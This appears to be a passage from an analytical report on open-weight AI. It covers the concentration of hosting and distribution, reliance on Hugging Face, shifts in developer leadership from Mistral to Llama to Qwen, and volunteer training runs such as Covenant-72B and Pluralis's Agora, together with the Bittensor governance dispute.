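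We can't measure how concentrated hosting is from the number of hosts alone. If the sixteen hosts Nagle and Yue found for DeepSeek-V3 had equal shares, the HHI would be 625. If one had 70 per cent and the others 2 per cent each, it would be 4,960. Hosts rarely publish how many tokens they serve for each model, so the true figure could be anywhere in between. Similar prices across hosts suggest that customers have real alternatives, whatever the shares are.

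### Reliance on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main place where people find and download open-weight models, which makes distribution one of the most concentrated layers of open-weight AI, though also one of the easiest to replace. The site had more than 3 million public models by December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

A Hugging Face outage would not affect anyone who had saved the weights, but it would stop programs that download a model each time they start. Downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averaged about 7 million a day in 2026, which suggests that many programs do this. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for selected files, such as a model's configuration file, so some counted downloads may not include the weights.

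Weights are ordinary files, so sites other than Hugging Face can host them. Lambert and Brand mention ModelScope, a Chinese alternative, and cloud companies that keep their own copies for customers. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, yet Chinese developers have become the leading publishers of open-weight models. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, users could still get them elsewhere, though it would take time to update all the software that downloads them from Hugging Face.

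Tampering could do more damage than an outage. An intruder who replaced a popular model's files could spread an altered version to many users before anyone noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this a realistic concern. Users can protect themselves by comparing a file's hash with one the developer has published elsewhere, but automated programs make this check only if someone has set them up to.

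### What a leading developer controls

A leading developer can't alter the copies of an open model that people already have. For scientists, this is a practical advantage over closed models. Dong and colleagues found that about a third of papers using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one version that the company had since shut down. Nobody can rerun those experiments through the company's official service, but a researcher who saved an open model's weights can still run that model.

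A leading developer influences what others build next, because adapted models inherit much of their base model's knowledge and many of its faults. If Qwen has a security weakness, or gives slanted answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors, thousands of derivatives may share the problem until someone trains it out. The problem would spread without any decision by Alibaba, because so many people started from the same weights.

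The leader also has some power over people who want its next model, because it can delay the weights or publish them under a stricter licence. The harder it is to switch models, the more they would put up with. A customer of a host that offers several models may only have to change a setting and check the results. A developer who has fine-tuned Qwen has to repeat the training and testing on another base model. That may cost thousands of dollars for a small model, and much more for a large one with years of customised software around it.

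Switching is hardest for developers who need a very large base model, since few companies publish one. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases of 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. Their developers would find few other companies offering a successor of similar quality.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Leadership in open-weight language models has changed hands twice since 2023. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, after it released two strong models that people could run fairly cheaply. Meta's Llama 3 and its successor then took the lead, and Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 the next month and overtook Meta, first in new derivatives and then, in September 2025, in cumulative downloads.

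Leaders have risen and fallen even faster on OpenRouter. Meta's share of tokens from the top ten open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek had 75.6 per cent in June 2025 and 31.1 per cent seven months later. Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2 per cent within about a month of releasing one model. We would expect this if customers of hosts can switch easily and many want the best model at a given price.

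Downloads change more slowly. Llama was still the most downloaded Western model family at the end of 2025, although Meta had stopped updating it, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Some of those downloads come from habit, and some from old software that nobody has changed. But Hugging Face found that engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer has to keep publishing to stay ahead.

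Qwen's lead may last longer than Mistral's or Llama's. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes and updates them often, and most have licences with few restrictions. Rai also describes how more users can lead to more derivatives, which attract more users. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the growth didn't depend only on new releases.

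So far, though, Qwen has led while its models were also among the best available at most sizes, so we can't yet tell whether people build on them out of loyalty or because they are good. If another developer publishes clearly better small models under an equally permissive licence and Qwen still has most new derivatives a year later, switching is harder than the history of Mistral and Llama suggests.

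## Training by volunteers over the internet

Every leading open-weight model so far has come from a company that paid for the training run. Some projects try to do without such a company by letting strangers contribute computing power to one run over the internet, sometimes in exchange for tokens. This is the closest thing in AI to Bitcoin mining. In March 2026 one project published a model about as good as a leading open-weight model of 2023. Its training used roughly a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4's, the largest in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates.

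### Why training is harder to share than mining

A miner can work alone for days, because no guess depends on another. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. In the simplest way of sharing the work, every machine holds a copy of the model, processes different text, and calculates how each weight should change. All the machines then average their results before any starts the next step.

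Those results contain one number for every weight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that one exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 8 days on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

Training work is also harder to check than mining work. A mining pool can check a share with a single hash, and a wrong guess does no harm. Checking a training update exactly requires repeating the work, and even a correct repeat on a different chip can give slightly different numbers. A bad update that goes undetected makes the shared model worse for everyone.

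Post-training on problems with checkable answers is more like mining. Many machines can attempt problems separately, using slightly outdated copies of the model, and a program can mark the answers. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an open-weight model made by Alibaba. The machines that attempted the problems did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that later tests suggested INTELLECT-2 was weaker than the model it started from, but notes that the cause may be unrelated to how Prime Intellect spread the work. The method also needs a pre-trained model, and pre-training is hard to split among many machines.

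### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each machine take many training steps on its own copy of the model before it exchanges anything. The machines then average their total changes. The researchers left up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500.

The efficiency loss grows with the number of copies. In the results that Epoch AI cites, going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that trend held up to 10,000 copies, far beyond the eight measured, a run would need six times as much computation as it would in one data centre.

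Machines can also send less in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run that used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at full precision would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of that to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. The machines also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent everything at every step.

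A round of that run consisted of 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of everything else, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect, reached 82 per cent with a model a seventh of the size.

Collecting the updates in 70 seconds probably required much faster connections than the 500 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues give as the download limit. Each participant had to download updates of about 2 gigabytes each from up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. Doing it in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits a second, so the intended figure may be 500 megabytes a second, which few home connections can reach.

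### Splitting the model between machines

In both runs, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Volunteers can use ordinary graphics cards only if each card holds just part of the model.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the start-up Pluralis Research for training a model on volunteers' machines over the internet. The system divides the model into seven consecutive stages, and several machines hold copies of each stage. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passes the result to a machine in the second, and so on to the last, which measures the error. The program then goes back through the same machines in reverse order so that each can work out how its weights should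 change. It gives more work to the faster machines and skips any that fail.

For 4,096 tokens in Pluralis's model, the results passed between stages come to 671 megabits. Sending them takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection, while a typical machine needs less than 0.3 seconds for the computation. Agora therefore restricts what each stage can add to the running result, so that about 51 numbers per token, instead of 5,120, fully describe that result. The transfer then takes about 0.03 seconds, plus the delay on the line. The restriction reduces the model's capacity somewhat, leaving it with 8.6 billion trainable weights, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same shape.

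The copies of each stage also have to stay similar, so every 20 steps they average 5 per cent of their weights in the background. Each weight is therefore averaged once every 400 steps.

Larger models are easier to split this way in one respect. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so a slow connection delays the work less. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose giving each part of the model its own training target, so that the parts don't need to exchange results during training. They have tried this only at a tiny scale, where their model came close to one trained in the normal way.

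### Checking strangers' work

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A program called a validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update and measures again. The more the error falls, the higher that participant's score. To save time, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking.

A participant could cheat by copying someone else's update, so Gauntlet assigns each participant specific text to train on. If an update improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text, the participant gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales the updates to a similar size so one huge update can't outweigh the rest. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each step, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them.

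Anyone who repeats the check on a Bitcoin miner's work gets the same answer, but a Gauntlet score depends on which text the validator selects and how the designers weight the tests. Whoever runs the validator therefore has a power over participants that nobody has over Bitcoin miners.

Agora relies more on checking machines before they join. A central service called the Authorizer tests whether a machine is fast enough and runs unmodified software, then issues a pass that expires unless the service renews it. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, and anyone who met the requirements could apply. But the operator could refuse or expel a participant, which nobody can do to a Bitcoin miner.

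### The main runs

The table estimates each run's computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Run | Participants and hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | approved; up to 14 machines with 112 H100 chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | approved | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
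| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | open; about 17 at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | open to approved types of graphics card; 330 machines over 40 days | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |

More computation did not always produce a better model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent. A checkpoint from the first run of Consilience, a model from the start-up Nous Research, had used almost five times the computation but scored 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing.

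Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023 and trained with nearly twice the computation, scored 65.6 per cent on the same test. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a passage, scoring 84.3 to Covenant-72B's 80.6. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

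This is good evidence that strangers can train a usable model together, but it is a poor measure of how much quality is lost by training this way. Public training data had improved a lot since 2023, and Covenant-72B finished its training on selected higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. The better data could have hidden a substantial loss of quality from compression.

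For a closer comparison, Pluralis trained a reference model on the same data in an ordinary cluster for just under half as many steps. The reference had only slightly lower error. Because it used the same compressed design, the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did. The volunteer run processed tokens at 63 per cent of the speed that an H100 cluster with the same total rated power would reach.

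### The gap in computing power

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest volunteer training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest company runs. Volunteer runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while company runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in five to five and a half years.

So far 2026 has fallen short of that. Twenty times Consilience's computation would be about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that amount, and Pluralis-8B was smaller than every earlier run in the table. Unless someone has finished a much larger run since the summer, growth has slowed sharply.

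The gap with other open-weight developers looks very different. DeepSeek-V3 took about 7 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, Covenant-72B's computation would have cost a company around $800,000. According to Epoch AI's figures, one large American data centre could perform the same computation in less than half an hour.

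Two comparisons give a sense of how far volunteer networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2020. At that rate, 100 days would be enough to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the figure gives only a rough idea of scale. Bitcoin's machines and sites are worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a training run six times the size of Grok 4's. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably won't catch up this decade.

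The Bitcoin comparison assumes that a training network could match Bitcoin's funding as well as its hardware. Miners built that hardware because the network pays them tens of millions of dollars a day. A training network would have to find a similar sum, and it can't rely on a scheduled supply of new coins that people already value.

### Who supplies the machines

Pluralis provided much of the computing power for its own run. Only its machines worked on the first and last stages, which had 30 per cent of the run's rated computing power (12,091 of 39,749 trillion operations a second). It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were the same type as its others, Pluralis would have supplied about 56 per cent of the total, and the Nakamoto coefficient would have been 1.

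Pluralis also decided who could join, and only its machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and that the goal is a system without a central organiser.

More people volunteered than the run could admit at once. It took about 60 at a time and reached that limit within two days. Over the whole run, 612 internet addresses asked to join and 208 got in, after a median wait of almost six hours. The limit exists partly because extra copies of a stage drift apart and slow the learning. Covenant-72B similarly capped each round at 20 contributors. Bitcoin needs no such limit, because another miner can't make anyone else's guesses less valid.

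Many of these volunteers seem more likely to have used rented servers than gaming computers at home. The median machine in the Pluralis run had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than home computers have, and a fifth of the machines used a data-centre graphics card.

Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B, based on blockchain registrations. They say "at least" because a registration can change hands, but one person can also hold several, so the number of people could be lower. Splitting identities in this way also defeats rules favouring small miners. If the 17 or so contributors in a typical round were separate and equal, the HHI would be about 590, and it would take nine of them to make up more than half of the total. Even then, a few dozen owners of expensive servers is a much smaller group than the tens of thousands of people who mine bitcoin.

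Pluralis hopes eventually to pay contributors by charging people to use the model. They would have to pay the network because no participant would ever have all the weights. In the 2026 run, however, Pluralis itself held the whole model because it had machines in every stage. If the plan works, it could solve the funding problem that open-weight developers face, but the model would no longer be open-weight, since nobody could download it.

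### Who controls Bittensor

The start-up Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. Bittensor is made up of projects called subnets, each with an owner who writes the rules for scoring work. Validators apply the rules, and the people who do the work, called miners, earn tokens according to their scores. Under rules from 2025, 41 per cent of the tokens a subnet issues go to its miners, 41 per cent to its validators and 18 per cent to its owner.

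Validators with more stake (tokens they or their backers have locked up) have more influence over who gets paid. One large holder, Yuma, has more than $200 million staked, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. At the price of TAO in mid-April 2026, that would have been about 7 per cent of all tokens in circulation, and a larger share of those staked. Yuma belongs to Digital Currency Group, which also owns Foundry, the largest Bitcoin pool. Yuma's holding shows little about how the rest of the stake is distributed, and some of it may belong to clients.

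Three people hold the keys needed to approve upgrades to Bittensor's software. On 9 April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network, saying that one man really controlled all three votes. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of stopping token payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away its control of its own community channels and timing large token sales to put pressure on it. Steeves did not answer the accusations directly, but wrote that the outcome would be subnets that could run without an owner in charge.

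Outsiders can't easily tell which account of the dispute is right, but the network does have the three-person arrangement, and Bitcoin has nothing like it. If Dare is right that Steeves could cut off a subnet's payments, contributors to a training run that supposedly had no owner depended on one person's goodwill.

Bittensor also depended heavily on Covenant. TAO fell from about $338 to $253 overnight, losing close to $900 million in market value, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) adds that Dare sold tokens within hours of the announcement. A fall of that size cuts the income of a miner paid in TAO by a quarter, while chip costs stay the same.

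Pay was already a problem before the split. In TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the team says token prices and the cost of B200 chips left miners little room to improve their methods. The run also needed a longer schedule because fewer people took part than planned. When contributors leave, fewer people share the same 41 per cent of the subnet's tokens, and Lidin and colleagues credit the reward system with drawing in replacements quickly. But a training run has no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, so it slows down until the empty places are filled.

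### What happened to the project

Covenant AI said it would continue elsewhere. The weights of Covenant-72B are public under a permissive licence, so the model remained available after the dispute, and anyone can build on it.

Its old subnet, now called Teutonic, runs a different kind of contest. It began on 13 April with a small, one-billion-parameter model, and challengers submit versions that replace the current best if they beat it (according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*). This requires hardly any communication during training, and comparing two finished models is simpler than scoring thousands of updates. But each challenger has to train the whole model alone, and losing challengers' work doesn't go into the winning version. Participants therefore lose the main benefit of pooling, which is being able to train a model too large for any one of them.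 Steeves, whom Covenant accused of holding too much control, has been announcing the subnet's plans.

The contest has produced one finished base model, Teutonic-I. According to Teutonic's model card, nobody has independently reproduced the model's test results, and the card omits details needed to do so. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes a larger successor with 110 billion parameters, which had only random weights at the time. The subnet's operators have also talked of a trillion-parameter run.

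### Who would gain from better methods

The hopeful case for volunteer training depends on idle hardware. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre had less than 2 per cent of them. If some of the rest could work together when their owners didn't need them, open-weight models would no longer depend entirely on a sponsor's decision to publish. Kryś and colleagues think such training could matter most if today's open-weight developers stop releasing weights, and that models with many owners could check concentrated power.

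Home computers may have a cost advantage in AI training that they lack in mining. Suppose a computer with an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, draws 0.75 kilowatts, and its owner pays 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. At Agora's efficiency, seven or eight such computers would do the work of one H100, using roughly a dollar of electricity an hour. DeepSeek valued chips similar to the H100 at $2 an hour. Most of the cost of AI computing is the chip, and the owner of a gaming computer has already paid for that. The advantage disappears for anyone who has to buy or rent the card, as many of Pluralis's contributors probably did.

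Large companies can use the same methods, though, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any that work. These companies already train across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread one run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of private fibre. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres and at most 5 per cent to the training time.

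The methods matter more to volunteers because they make otherwise impossible training runs feasible. A company with private fibre can exchange full updates at every step without them, but they still give it access to more electricity, and it already has the chips to use it. Most of those 15.7 million H100-equivalents belong to large companies, so most of the idle ones probably do too. Better methods could therefore help volunteers train much larger models but still leave them as far behind companies as they are now.

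Dispersed training would also be harder to supervise. Governments can find a large data centre and order its owner to stop a run. If a run used thousands of machines in many countries and had no organiser, there might be nobody they could order to stop it. Every dispersed run so far has had an operator who could have ended it.

Medium-sized organisations that know one another may be more realistic users of this kind of training. Suppose twenty universities and companies each contributed 1,000 H100s for 60 days. After losses from training twenty separate copies, they could do about 2 × 10²⁵ useful operations, roughly four times what Kimi K2.5 took. They would need contracts more than scoring systems, because each would know who had sent a bad update. The group would not be permissionless, but it could become another serious developer of open-weight models without any member paying for the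 whole run.
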